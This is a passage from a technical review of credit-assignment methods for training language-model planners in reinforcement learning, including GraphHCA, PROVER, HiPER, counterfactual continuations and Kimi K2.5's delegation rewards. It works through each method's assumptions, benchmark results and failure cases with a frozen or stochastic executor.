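| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

The largest gain over GiGPO came on Sokoban, where a move always has the same effect and positions often recur. Comparing numbers between papers is risky. GRPO scored 71.4% on WebShop with the 1.5B model in this table, but 56.8% in GiGPO's original experiments. That 14.6-point gap is larger than any between the methods on WebShop in this table.

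Cheng and colleagues prove that steps closer to the goal receive more credit when the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When results vary, the shortest successful route may not be the most reliable. In the state with the right name, for example, the planner can answer immediately or take a careful route of three more decisions. With $\omega = 0.9$, an immediate answer scores 0.90 when it succeeds and about 0.66 when it fails, or 0.86 on average. The first step of the careful route scores $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. GraphGPO's step score is therefore higher for the immediate answer, although it fails three times as often.

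### GraphHCA: averaging over what happened next

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of graph but estimates each state's chance of success instead of its shortest distance from the goal. It starts from hindsight credit assignment, which compares how often a decision appears in successful rollouts with how often it appears in all rollouts. In 100 rollouts of the library question, the planner opens with the history page in half of all rollouts and in 35 of the 50 successful ones (70%), so the ratio is $0.70/0.50 = 1.4$.

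By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. If every decision leads to one fixed next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then $Q(s,a) = V(s')$. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \log V(s') - \log V(s).$$

GraphHCA estimates these values from the graph, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. The value of any other state is a discounted average over the steps that rollouts took from it:

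$$\hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{a}\hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s'_a), \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $\hat q(a\mid s)$ is how often the agent chose $a$ in that state. The code repeats this calculation until the values settle, standardises the credits of steps that leave the same state, and adds the ordinary advantage. Because it averages over all the observed routes, one lucky success no longer makes a poor state look good. On ALFWorld, GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points and the best other step-level method by up to 4.7.

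The formula is valid only if transitions are deterministic, and they are not when the frozen executor samples its replies. After the planner chooses the history page, the correct value ratio is 1.4, but the formula gives $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ if the executor reads the page correctly and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ if it does not.

Averaging the logarithms over many rollouts does not fix this, and can reverse a ranking. Suppose one instruction always leads to a state with a 0.40 chance of success, while another leads half the time to a state with a 0.90 chance and half the time to one with a 0.05 chance. The second instruction is better, because its average chance of success is 0.475. But the average logarithm is $-0.92$ for the first and $-1.55$ for the second, so GraphHCA would score the first higher.

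### Why exact states rarely recur with a frozen language model

ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods because they describe each situation in fixed wording, so two agents in the same room read the same text. A frozen language model usually phrases its replies differently each time. One reply might name the architect in a full sentence and another in a list with a link to the source, so the transcripts differ even though each reply gives the planner the same information.

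Suppose the executor has ten equally likely ways to word each reply. Even if the planner makes identical decisions, two transcripts match 10% of the time after one reply and 0.1% of the time after three. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs falls from 2.8 to 0.028. The planner's wording also varies, which makes matches even rarer.

A developer could ignore the wording and match states by the underlying environment, such as the web page or the file contents. Cheng and colleagues do something similar by building states only from the deterministic parts of each observation. But the planner chooses its next instruction based on what the executor reported, so two rollouts with identical files may still be in very different states if the executor described the files wrongly in one of them.

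Another option is to match states with similar meanings, which GiGPO suggests for future work. This is risky when a small difference in wording matters a lot. A similarity measure may rate two reports as almost identical if they differ only in the architect's first name, even though one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. ProGPO limits the effect of bad matches by using similar states only to estimate state values, never to compare decisions directly. Asking the executor to reply in fixed fields, such as a name and a source, would be safer, but it would restrict what the executor can tell the planner.

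### Learning to predict the outcome

PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the transcript so far. It doesn't need exact repeats, because it can learn from similar transcripts. PPO uses the critic's prediction $\hat V$ to calculate credit, and a setting called $\lambda$ controls how far that credit relies on later predictions. With no discounting and only a final reward, the two extremes are

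$$\lambda = 1:\; R - \hat V(s_t), \qquad\qquad \lambda = 0:\; \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a poor prediction adds noise but does not change the average update, because the critic predicts before the planner makes its decision. With $\lambda = 0$, errors in the next prediction directly change the credit. Suppose the executor confidently reports the wrong architect, and the critic estimates a 0.60 chance of success when the true chance is 0.10. The opening instruction then gets a credit of $+0.10$ instead of $-0.40$.

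*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant large-scale test. It trained a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, sometimes over more than 300 turns. The reward was the number of automated checks the final result passed, divided by 20. *T1* used PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and a critic as large as the model.

The model started at 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks. PPO raised this to 56.2% after 10 training steps and 64.0% after 110. GRPO, with the same tasks, reward and hardware budget, scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps. The researchers give three reasons for the difference:

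- Groups with equal rewards teach GRPO nothing, and the others provide only broadcast credit.
- GRPO needs several attempts per task, so a batch covers fewer tasks. With groups of eight, 512 attempts cover 64 tasks, while PPO can use one attempt for each of 512 tasks.
- A group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes. PPO can cancel the slowest rollouts without spoiling a comparison, although this removes some of the hardest tasks from training.

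The result favours PPO but is not conclusive. After 10 steps, the gap was four tasks, while repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about three. The critic had also already trained for a full pass over about 14,600 other tasks. The first reason is weaker here than with a pass-or-fail reward, because attempts can pass different numbers of checks. Ties are still likely on tasks with only a few checks.

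The second reason may matter more with a paid executor. GRPO needs repeated paid calls to the executor to compute its baseline, whereas a critic runs on the developer's own hardware. In a group of eight rollouts, all eight contribute to the update, but they give the model experience of only one task.

### What a critic costs and where it fails

T1's critic and the trained model took turns on the same processors. Memory was the main constraint, and the first attempt to train both together ran out of it. A small planner paired with a large frozen executor would need less memory for the critic, which need not be as large as the executor. However, a small critic may judge a large executor's work poorly.

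An untrained critic can also make learning much noisier. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in rewards a critic predicts. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than a constant. In an earlier T1 run, an untrained critic started at $-33.6$, so subtracting its predictions left about 35 times the original variance. Its score was negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps. When the critic was trained separately beforehand, its score settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

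A critic could score highly without being able to tell good states from bad ones within a task. T1's tasks have a median of four checks and a maximum of about 35, so a critic could predict much of the reward just by recognising the task. This might help explain why, with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate moved the critic's first positive score from step 50 to step 30 but left the reward flat. Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute the flat reward to the tasks and the reward itself, since a critic cannot detect progress that the reward doesn't measure.

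Results with smaller models are mixed. In GiGPO's ALFWorld experiments with a 1.5B model, PPO with a critic scored 54.4%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With the 7B model, PPO scored 80.4% and GRPO scored 77.6%.

### HiPER: separate values for plans and actions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to act as both planner and executor. At each turn, the model decides whether to keep or change its subgoal, writes the subgoal and chooses an action. For example, it may keep the subgoal "find a cup" while searching several shelves.

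The critic makes two kinds of prediction. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected reward when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected reward once it has chosen subgoal $o$. If subgoal $k$ starts at turn $b_k$, then with no discounting and only a final reward, the basic credits are

$$\delta_k^{\text{high}} = V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k}), \qquad \delta_t^{\text{low}} = V_t^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_k).$$

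The first measures progress over a whole subgoal, and the second measures progress from one action. $V_t^{\text{next}}$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},o_k)$ while the subgoal continues and $V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$ when it ends. At the end of the task, the final reward takes the place of the next value. As in PPO, $\lambda$ controls how many later credits count towards each decision. The choice to keep or change a subgoal gets its own credit:

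$$(q_t-\beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big),$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for a change and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_t$ is the model's probability of changing. Peng and colleagues call the whole scheme hierarchical advantage estimation. They prove that the expected update is correct if both value predictions are exact and $\lambda = 1$ at both levels.

With a 7B model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO. Part of the gain comes from asking the model to write subgoals at all. The researchers tested this with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld:

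| Method | Ordinary prompt (%) | Prompt with subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

The subgoal prompt alone raised PPO by 13.1 points, and hierarchical credit added another 14.0. With the same prompt, HiPER scored 4.2 points higher than GiGPO, whose results had a standard deviation of 3.6 between runs.

HiPER updates the weights that produce both the subgoals and the actions, so it does not test a frozen executor. The experiments with RTPO, GiGPO, HGPO, ProGPO, GraphGPO, GraphHCA and T1 also trained a single agent that acted for itself. The closest test with a frozen model is Tang, Liu and Sarabi's memory-writing method, but it gets its baseline from extra runs of the frozen reader.

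HiPER's two predictions could be especially useful with a frozen executor. If each subgoal were an instruction from the planner, $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ would be the chance of success after the instruction but before the executor replied. Subtracting $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ would then give the planner's true advantage, without the luck of the reply. For the history-page instruction, this is $0.70 - 0.50 = +0.20$, whether or not the executor goes on to read the page correctly. HiPER itself credits subgoals using what happened afterwards, which includes that luck. Using the difference between the two predictions instead would depend entirely on how well the critic predicts the executor's response to different instructions, and an error of a few percentage points could be larger than the advantage itself.

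## Re-running from a chosen step

A developer can measure the value of a state instead of predicting it. The training code saves the state, runs the current planner and the frozen executor from there to the end several times, and counts the successes. Each of these runs is called a continuation. Critics and state grouping estimate values from rollouts that training has already collected. Continuations require extra executor calls, but they test the exact state.

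To judge a decision, the code runs $K$ continuations from the state before it and $K$ from the point just after it, and subtracts one success rate from the other:

$$\hat A = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{after}} - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{before}}.$$

In the library example, continuations from the start, where the planner chooses its opening afresh each time, succeed 50% of the time. Continuations that begin with the history-page instruction already written succeed 70% of the time. The difference averages $+0.20$, the true advantage. But with eight continuations on each side, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, so it will often have the wrong sign.

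A continuation's reward still depends on chance events after the decision, so telling apart the two instructions in the earlier 20-turn task would take about 400 continuations, the same number as with ordinary rollouts. But each continuation runs only the remaining turns, and all of them start from the same state, which ordinary rollouts might reach only once.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to mathematical reasoning, replacing PPO's critic with nine continuations from each step of a solution. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. For most of training, PPO's critic was close to chance at picking the best of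 five possible next steps. Most steps barely changed the chance of success, which suggests that testing every step wastes most of the effort.

### Before or after the executor's reply

Kazemnejad and colleagues subtract the value of one state from the value of the next. They note that this difference equals the advantage only because their environment is deterministic. A system whose frozen executor samples its replies does not meet that condition.

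If the code restarts after the executor's reply, running more continuations doesn't remove the random variation that this one reply adds to the estimate. With eight continuations on each side, the estimate for the history-page instruction then has a standard deviation of about 0.40.

Restarting between the instruction and the reply lowers it to 0.24, because the executor then generates a new reply in every continuation. This requires one more executor call per continuation.

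### PROVER: testing only the decisions that look important

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limit the cost by testing one short segment per group. Their method, PROVER, works in three stages:

1. In a group with one, two or three successes out of eight, the code takes the shortest successful rollout. A judge model compares it with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
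2. The code restores the states immediately before and after the segment and runs eight continuations from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the code adds the difference to the group-relative advantage of every token the model wrote in that segment. Otherwise the rollout keeps its ordinary credit.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, so each success has an advantage of $+0.75$. If two of eight continuations started just before the segment succeed, and five of eight started just after it succeed, the success rate rises by 0.375. The tokens in the segment then get $0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125$, and the rest of the rollout keeps 0.75. The judge only chooses which segment to test, so a persuasive but mistaken judgement earns no credit by itself.

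Jung and colleagues trained two models on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The baselines include SPO-chain, which divides each successful rollout into fixed thirds and tests them with continuations; SPO-tree, which branches at fixed points; and CriticSearch, which uses a judge's scores directly as credit. The table shows success or accuracy in percent.

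| Method | 2B model, average | 4B model, average | 4B, ALFWorld | 4B, WebShop | 4B, SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, matched budget | 53.6 | 59.8 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 46.0 | 42.9 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
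| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

PROVER's gains over GRPO are 9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms, or 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points. The budget-matched version of GRPO uses PROVER's extra runs for larger groups and gains nothing on average, so more sampling alone does not explain the benefit. The reported uncertainty covers repeated evaluations of a trained model but not variation between training runs, which could matter for the smaller gaps. On ALFWorld, the 4B model's gain over GRPO is six games out of 134.

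The gains over GRPO depended on choosing the segment well. When the researchers replaced the judge with random choice, the 4B model scored 94.0% on ALFWorld, 42.4% on WebShop and 42.8% on SearchQA, little better than GRPO on two benchmarks and worse on the third. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the judge's segments had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of random ones. Using the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge produced a weaker model than using GPT-5.4 mini on all three benchmarks.

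PROVER's overhead was modest. With the 4B model, it generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on SearchQA. Time per training step rose from 3.39 to 3.73 minutes on ALFWorld and from 1.39 to 2.25 on SearchQA, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per step. One reason is that few groups qualified for testing, about one to three of the 16 in a typical step, judging by the sizes of the budget-matched groups. The overhead would be larger on harder tasks, where more groups have only one to three successes.

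### Crediting only the positive estimates

If a segment makes no difference, estimates of its effect are above zero as often as below, and they average zero. PROVER keeps the positive estimates and replaces the negative ones with zero, so the segment's average bonus is positive.

Suppose continuations succeed half the time both before and after a segment, and the code runs four on each side. The estimate is positive 36% of the time, negative 36% and zero 27%. The positive estimates average 0.38, so the mean bonus, before any weighting, is

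$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat A, 0)\big] \approx 0.36 \times 0.38 \approx 0.14.$$

With PROVER's default of eight runs on each side, the bias is still about 0.10. It shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the bias and claim unbiasedness only for the raw estimate.

The harm this does depends on the judge. If several options are equally good and the judge is equally likely to pick the segment whichever option the model chose, the undeserved bonuses cancel out on average. If the judge tends to pick a certain kind of action, such as long and detailed searches, the bonuses will reinforce that habit even if it never helps.

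Discarding negative estimates would cause a further problem when the frozen executor samples its replies. Suppose a planner chooses equally often between two instructions. The safe one always leads to a state with a 0.40 chance of success. The risky one leads half the time to a state with a 0.60 chance and half the time to one with a 0.10 chance, which averages 0.35. The value before the choice is therefore 0.375. Even with perfect estimates, restarting after the reply gives the safe instruction a bonus of 0.025 and gives the risky one a bonus of 0.225 after a lucky reply. Unlucky replies should cancel this out, but they bring no penalty, so the bonus favours the worse instruction. PROVER's experiments avoid this problem because its analysis assumes that a segment always has the same result, which is reasonable for its three benchmarks.

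### Comparing a decision with one alternative

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an agent that fixes software bugs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a project that the code can save and restore. In each rollout, the method picks up to four steps where the model was uncertain, preferring steps that change files. At each step it restores the sandbox, makes the model take a different action, and runs one continuation. The credit for the original action is the original reward minus the reward of this alternative, and the method keeps negative values.

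Comparing two actions with a single run of each is noisy. If both actions succeed half the time, the average squared credit is 0.50, twice the 0.25 from subtracting a task average of 0.5. If both succeed only 10% of the time, it is 0.18, which is less than the 0.25 from subtracting the same task average. The method therefore reduces noise mainly in states where the success rate is much higher or lower than the task's average.

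On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 41.7% with this method after 321 GPU-hours of training. Plain GRPO reached 36.4% in 188 GPU-hours with the same number of ordinary rollouts. Given equal time on the same hardware, GRPO reached 36.7%, so the extra time was far more useful for testing alternatives than for collecting more rollouts. Li, Wang and colleagues had first run every training task three times and kept only those that behaved consistently, so the result is weak evidence about environments that behave inconsistently.

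### How far to trust a few continuations

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable continuations are in teams of language models. In the simplest team, one model writes a plan and another uses it to solve a mathematics problem, and both models' weights stayed fixed for this test. They ranked several alternative plans by running four continuations of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 fresh continuations. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate rankings from 16 continuations. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

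Reliability was much lower in longer chains. When the researchers split the continuations for the opening decision into two halves, the rankings from the halves had a correlation of 0.64 in chains of two models, 0.15 in chains of five and 0.01 in chains of ten. This was mainly because the alternatives differed less in longer chains. The variance of their true values fell from 0.077 in the shortest chain to 0.003 in the longest, while the noise only doubled. The first model's role also contributed, since in the longest chain it only read the problem and had little to decide.

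Continuations also worked well as a training signal. With eight attempts per problem, a two-model team scored 82.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.5% when every message in an attempt shared one score and 69.3% with a critic. Answers were limited to only 512 tokens. Both models were learning, so the four solutions written for each plan also trained the second model. If that model were frozen, they would only be repeated runs of the same advice, which are usually not worth the compute.

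### What a restored state can establish

All these methods assume that the code can really return to the chosen state. Zhang sets out what follows if it can. Let $a$ be the original decision, $a'$ an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$, and $\rho$ the rules for everything afterwards, including the policy, the time limit, the checker and the treatment of randomness. The quantity to estimate is

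$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

The average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both branches start from the same full state, both decisions are possible in that state, and both branches follow the same rules. Using the same random numbers in both branches may reduce the noise without changing the expected difference.

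The credit a decision gets is relative to the alternative it is compared with. In the library example, the history-page instruction is worth $+0.20$ compared with the planner's average opening and $+0.40$ compared with searching for well-known architects. Han and colleagues measure uplift relative to having no reasoning trace. EASE tests a library edit by undoing it, which compares the edit with its absence.

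A saved transcript may not be enough to restore the state. Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the record contains everything that affects what happens next, restoring it is exact. If something is random but the system can redraw it from the same distribution, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier. If something is neither recorded nor redrawn, there is no guarantee.

For example, the planner might tell the executor to download the town's building records, and the executor downloads them and replies that the file is ready. If the code later restores the conversation but not the file, the executor will look for a file that does not exist in continuations that start after the instruction. A useful instruction will then appear worthless or even harmful, and running more continuations will reduce the noise in that estimate without correcting the error.

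### When the record cannot even settle the sign

Without restoration, old logs may not be enough to work out a decision's effect. Zhang proves that even whether the effect is positive or negative may be impossible to determine from text, action and outcome alone. In the proof, a hidden coin toss determines the action and can also affect the outcome. An unrecorded change of executor could confound the logs in the same way.

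Suppose a developer has two equally large sets of logs for the same task. The planner always gave short instructions in the first set and always gave detailed ones in the second. The provider replaced the executor between the two without telling anyone, and every attempt succeeded. The logs fit both of these worlds:

| Instruction and executor | In the logs? | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
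| Short, old version | Yes | Success | Success |
| Detailed, new version | Yes | Success | Success |
| Short, new version | No | Failure | Success |
| Detailed, old version | No | Success | Failure |
| Average effect of detailed instructions | – | +0.5 | −0.5 |

In World A, detailed instructions work with both versions, but short ones work only with the old version. In World B, short instructions work with both versions, but detailed ones work only with the new version. More logs of the same kind would not help distinguish the two worlds, because they never pair detailed instructions with the old version or short instructions with the new one.

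Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem as long as the planner chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded text. Both instructions then occur with both versions, so their success rates can be compared fairly. This is why broadcast credit stays correct on average even when part of the state is hidden. The problem returns if the developer trains on old logs in which something unrecorded influenced the choice, or if the planner's probabilities and the executor change at the same time.

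### Restoring an executor behind an API

An advisor that writes once, before the executor starts, presents the easiest case. The state is just the task and the prompt, so the developer can send them again. Restoration is harder for a planner in the middle of a long task, particularly when the executor is available only through an API:

- The provider may keep part of the state on its own servers, such as stored memory, an open tool session or reasoning that the API does not return.
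- The developer may be unable to repeat the executor's random choices. This adds noise but no bias if each new reply comes from the same distribution as the original.
- The provider may update the model under the same name. If the "before" runs use one version and the "after" runs another, the difference between them includes the effect of the update.
- Some tools act on the outside world. Code can restore a folder, but it cannot unsend an email, and a live web page may have changed since the first visit.

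Recording more of the state solves some of these problems. Chen, Sun and colleagues propose logging every tool's inputs, outputs, version and side effects, along with stored memory and decisions about which model acts next. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) saves the agent's context, recent memory, environment and tool state, and any unfinished files. To limit the effect of an update, a developer can alternate "before" and "after" runs instead of finishing one set first. Developers still cannot record state that the provider never exposes.

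The experiments above largely avoid these difficulties. Their household games, simulated shop, fixed Wikipedia copy and software sandboxes can all return to an earlier state, and none of the studies trained a planner for a frozen executor behind a commercial API.

### Measuring the noise floor

Running the same branch twice with nothing changed shows how much results vary by chance. The typical difference between two such runs is the noise floor, and an estimated effect means little unless it clearly exceeds that floor.

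If a state leads to success half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of eight continuations from it has a standard deviation of 0.25 from sampling alone. A wider spread suggests that something else is changing between runs. Repeating a branch on different days can reveal an executor update, but detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 40% takes about 200 runs on each day.

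Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the noise floor for individual tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems, using tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else. Matteson ran identical sets of continuations twice, with the same random seeds and the model's stored internal calculations still in memory. The two passes disagreed on whether a token helped, hurt or made no difference in 9% to 23% of the cases where at least one pass in the experiment had found an effect.

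A third pass sent the text to the model as a fresh prompt, which is usually all that an API allows. Disagreement rose by another 14 to 28 percentage points because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how the server groups and processes requests. These differences can change a word and then everything after it. In a test with software that removes this dependence, all three passes agreed completely, but a developer can install such software only on a server it controls.

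Most disagreements were over whether there was an effect at all, and outright reversals were much rarer. Matteson found no clear bias in either direction, so averages over many decisions are largely reliable, but selecting individual decisions is less so. When Matteson selected the tokens with the largest effects, the sets chosen with stored calculations and with fresh prompts overlapped by 0.34 to 0.90, where 1 means identical sets. The sets from two passes with stored calculations overlapped by 0.63 to 0.96. PROVER also makes this kind of selection when it decides which segments get a bonus.

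Repeated runs of a branch can match and still be wrong, because code that fails to restore a file in one run will fail to restore it in the other. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how well restoration works, against a standard fixed in advance, instead of assuming that it works. One simple check is to choose rollouts without looking at their outcomes, restore each at some middle turn, and continue without changing anything. If restoration works, the continuations should succeed as often as the originals on average. If the originals succeeded 50% of the time and the continuations succeed 40% of the time over several hundred runs, the code has probably failed to restore something that matters.

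### Which problems published methods address

Zhang examined the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models and recorded which of six problems each method was designed to address. A paper could count towards more than one problem.

| Problem | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Intermediate steps are hard to check | 32 |
| The same text can lead to different results because of hidden conditions | 24 |
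| Different kinds of action are hard to compare | 20 |
| The system cannot repeat a run exactly | 19 |
| The record leaves out part of the state | 10 |
| One model's output changes how another behaves | 7 |

The two least common problems are central to training through a frozen executor. The planner's words matter only through their effect on the executor, and the planner often receives only the executor's reports.

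These counts show what each method is meant to address, whether or not it succeeds. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and classifying them took judgement. Two researchers working independently agreed on 88.5% of the entries, and agreed least on intermediate checking and incomplete records. The survey also says the method of Chen, Sun and colleagues relies on a model's guess about what would have happened, but in their paper the method runs the alternatives.

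Of the 42 papers the survey counted, 39 reported testing their credit method separately from the rest of the system, but only 19 reported fully matching the model, data and budget in their comparisons. Only ten reported repeating the training to measure how much results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

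## Adding signals before the final outcome

Developers can also reward a planner before the task ends, for example when a judge model approves a step or a search returns a page containing the answer. These rewards depend on fewer decisions, so they are usually less noisy than a final reward. However, training may maximise the added reward at the expense of success. PROVER avoids most of this risk because its judge only chooses which segment to test, but several of the methods below use the judge's verdict as the reward.

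### Kimi K2.5: rewarding an orchestrator for delegating

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can use tools itself or create subagents that work on separate subtasks in parallel. As Kimi Team argues, freezing the subagents determines which model to update. It is still unclear which of the orchestrator's decisions deserve the credit.

Using several subagents also adds to the executor noise. If a task needs four subtasks and each subagent succeeds with probability 0.9, even a perfect split fails 34% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls decisions to create subagents non-identifiable. That is true of a single run, but a developer can estimate their average effect over many runs if the orchestrator delegates in only some of them.

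The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the solution. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards creating subagents to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone and 55% when it delegates, because it still delegates badly. Training on the outcome alone would lead it to stop delegating, even if practice would have raised the 55% to 75%. With a bonus of 0.1 for delegating, it earns more reward on average by delegating than by working alone.

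That bonus can cause a different failure, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards completed subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn this reward by handing out trivial subtasks.

Kimi Team reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the solution counts. This matters for tasks that a single agent does better. If the orchestrator succeeds 90% of the time alone and 85% when it delegates, a permanent bonus of 0.1 for delegating would keep it delegating. SkillOS's composite reward instead gives its extra terms fixed weights.

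Gradually reducing $\lambda_1$ may not work with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight rollouts fail and differ only in $r_{\text{parallel}}$, each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to $\lambda_1$, so $\lambda_1$ cancels. In such groups, a weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, and the bonus keeps its full influence until the weight is exactly zero.

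Kimi Team also limits the number of critical steps in a run, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which then take 5, 6 and 10 steps, the run has 11 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two equal halves lowers the count to 7. Adding a subagent with nothing useful to do does not lower the count, so the limit discourages pointless subagents.

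On searches for many separate items, the system raised the F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0%, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. Kimi Team does not report comparisons with versions that omit either extra term, keep the terms' weights constant or train the subagents too, so the contribution of each choice is unclear. Training began with small subagents and moved to larger ones, so the orchestrator may have learned early habits, such as splitting tasks very finely, that suit only the small ones.

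### Scoring each step against a labelled action

Another approach leaves the terminal reward out of the update and compares each decision with one from a successful run. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, used it to train a planner for scientific software, including algebra and astronomy programs. The planner, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, describes the next step. A frozen executor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, turns the description into a mouse or keyboard action. Training works as follows:

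1. An agent attempts automatically generated tasks, and a judge model reviews the screenshots.
2. If the judge finds that a run succeeded without errors or redundant steps, every action in it becomes a label.
3. At each labelled step, the planner writes several alternative plans, and the executor turns each one into an action.
4. A plan earns 1 if its action has the same type as the label, such as a click, and up to 1 more for matching its details, such as the position of the click.
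5. GRPO compares the plans written for that step.

All the plans in a group start from the same state, and nothing that happens later affects their reward. A longer task therefore adds no noise, and the only executor noise comes from a single action. However, the reward measures similarity to one particular run, so a keyboard shortcut that works just as well as the labelled click may receive no reward.

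The quality of the labels also depends on the judge's accuracy. On runs from ScienceBoard, the benchmark used in the experiments, 41.5% of the runs that the judge accepted on a single query had succeeded. Requiring several votes from two models raised this to 69.5%. If the judge was about as accurate on the training tasks, roughly three in ten accepted runs were failures, and their actions became labels too.

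Over eight attempts per task, the planner model alone succeeded 7.6% of the time and the executor alone 5.1%. Four specialist planners, each trained for one program and paired with the executor, reached 14.4%. A single planner trained to imitate about 770 of the specialists' runs reached 21.0%. Sun and colleagues do not report a result for the untrained planner with the same executor, so some of the gain may come from combining the two models.

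*Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from an expert model instead. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without a separate executor, on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. The expert, a 70-billion-parameter model, supplied about 100 successful runs per recipe, which they filtered for the fewest steps. The small model first imitated these runs and then trained on individual steps with GRPO, receiving a reward for choosing the expert's action. The table shows success rates in percent.

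| Recipe | Expert | Imitation only | Imitation, then single-step GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 53 | 30 | 73 |
| Cheeseburger | 73 | 57 | 70 |
| Double cheeseburger | 20 | 13 | 30 |

Each figure comes from three trials in each of ten kitchens, so one run changes a figure by about three percentage points. The method still worked with some bad labels. When the researchers replaced the expert's action with a worse one in half of the states, success on the burger task fell from 73% to 50%.

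Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability $P$ of finishing in the minimum number of steps:

$$P_{\text{after}} \ge P_{\text{before}} - 4\delta\,(T-t).$$

Here $T-t$ is the number of steps left, and $\delta$ limits how much the model's action probabilities can differ between a state it meets in use and a matching state from training. The bound limits how much harm training can do but does not guarantee any improvement. It also weakens quickly as $T-t$ grows. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 23 steps left, it allows a fall of 92 percentage points.

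Training covers only states on the expert's route, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. A planner with a frozen executor would have the same problem whenever the executor's reply took it off that route.

### Rewarding the search instead of the answer

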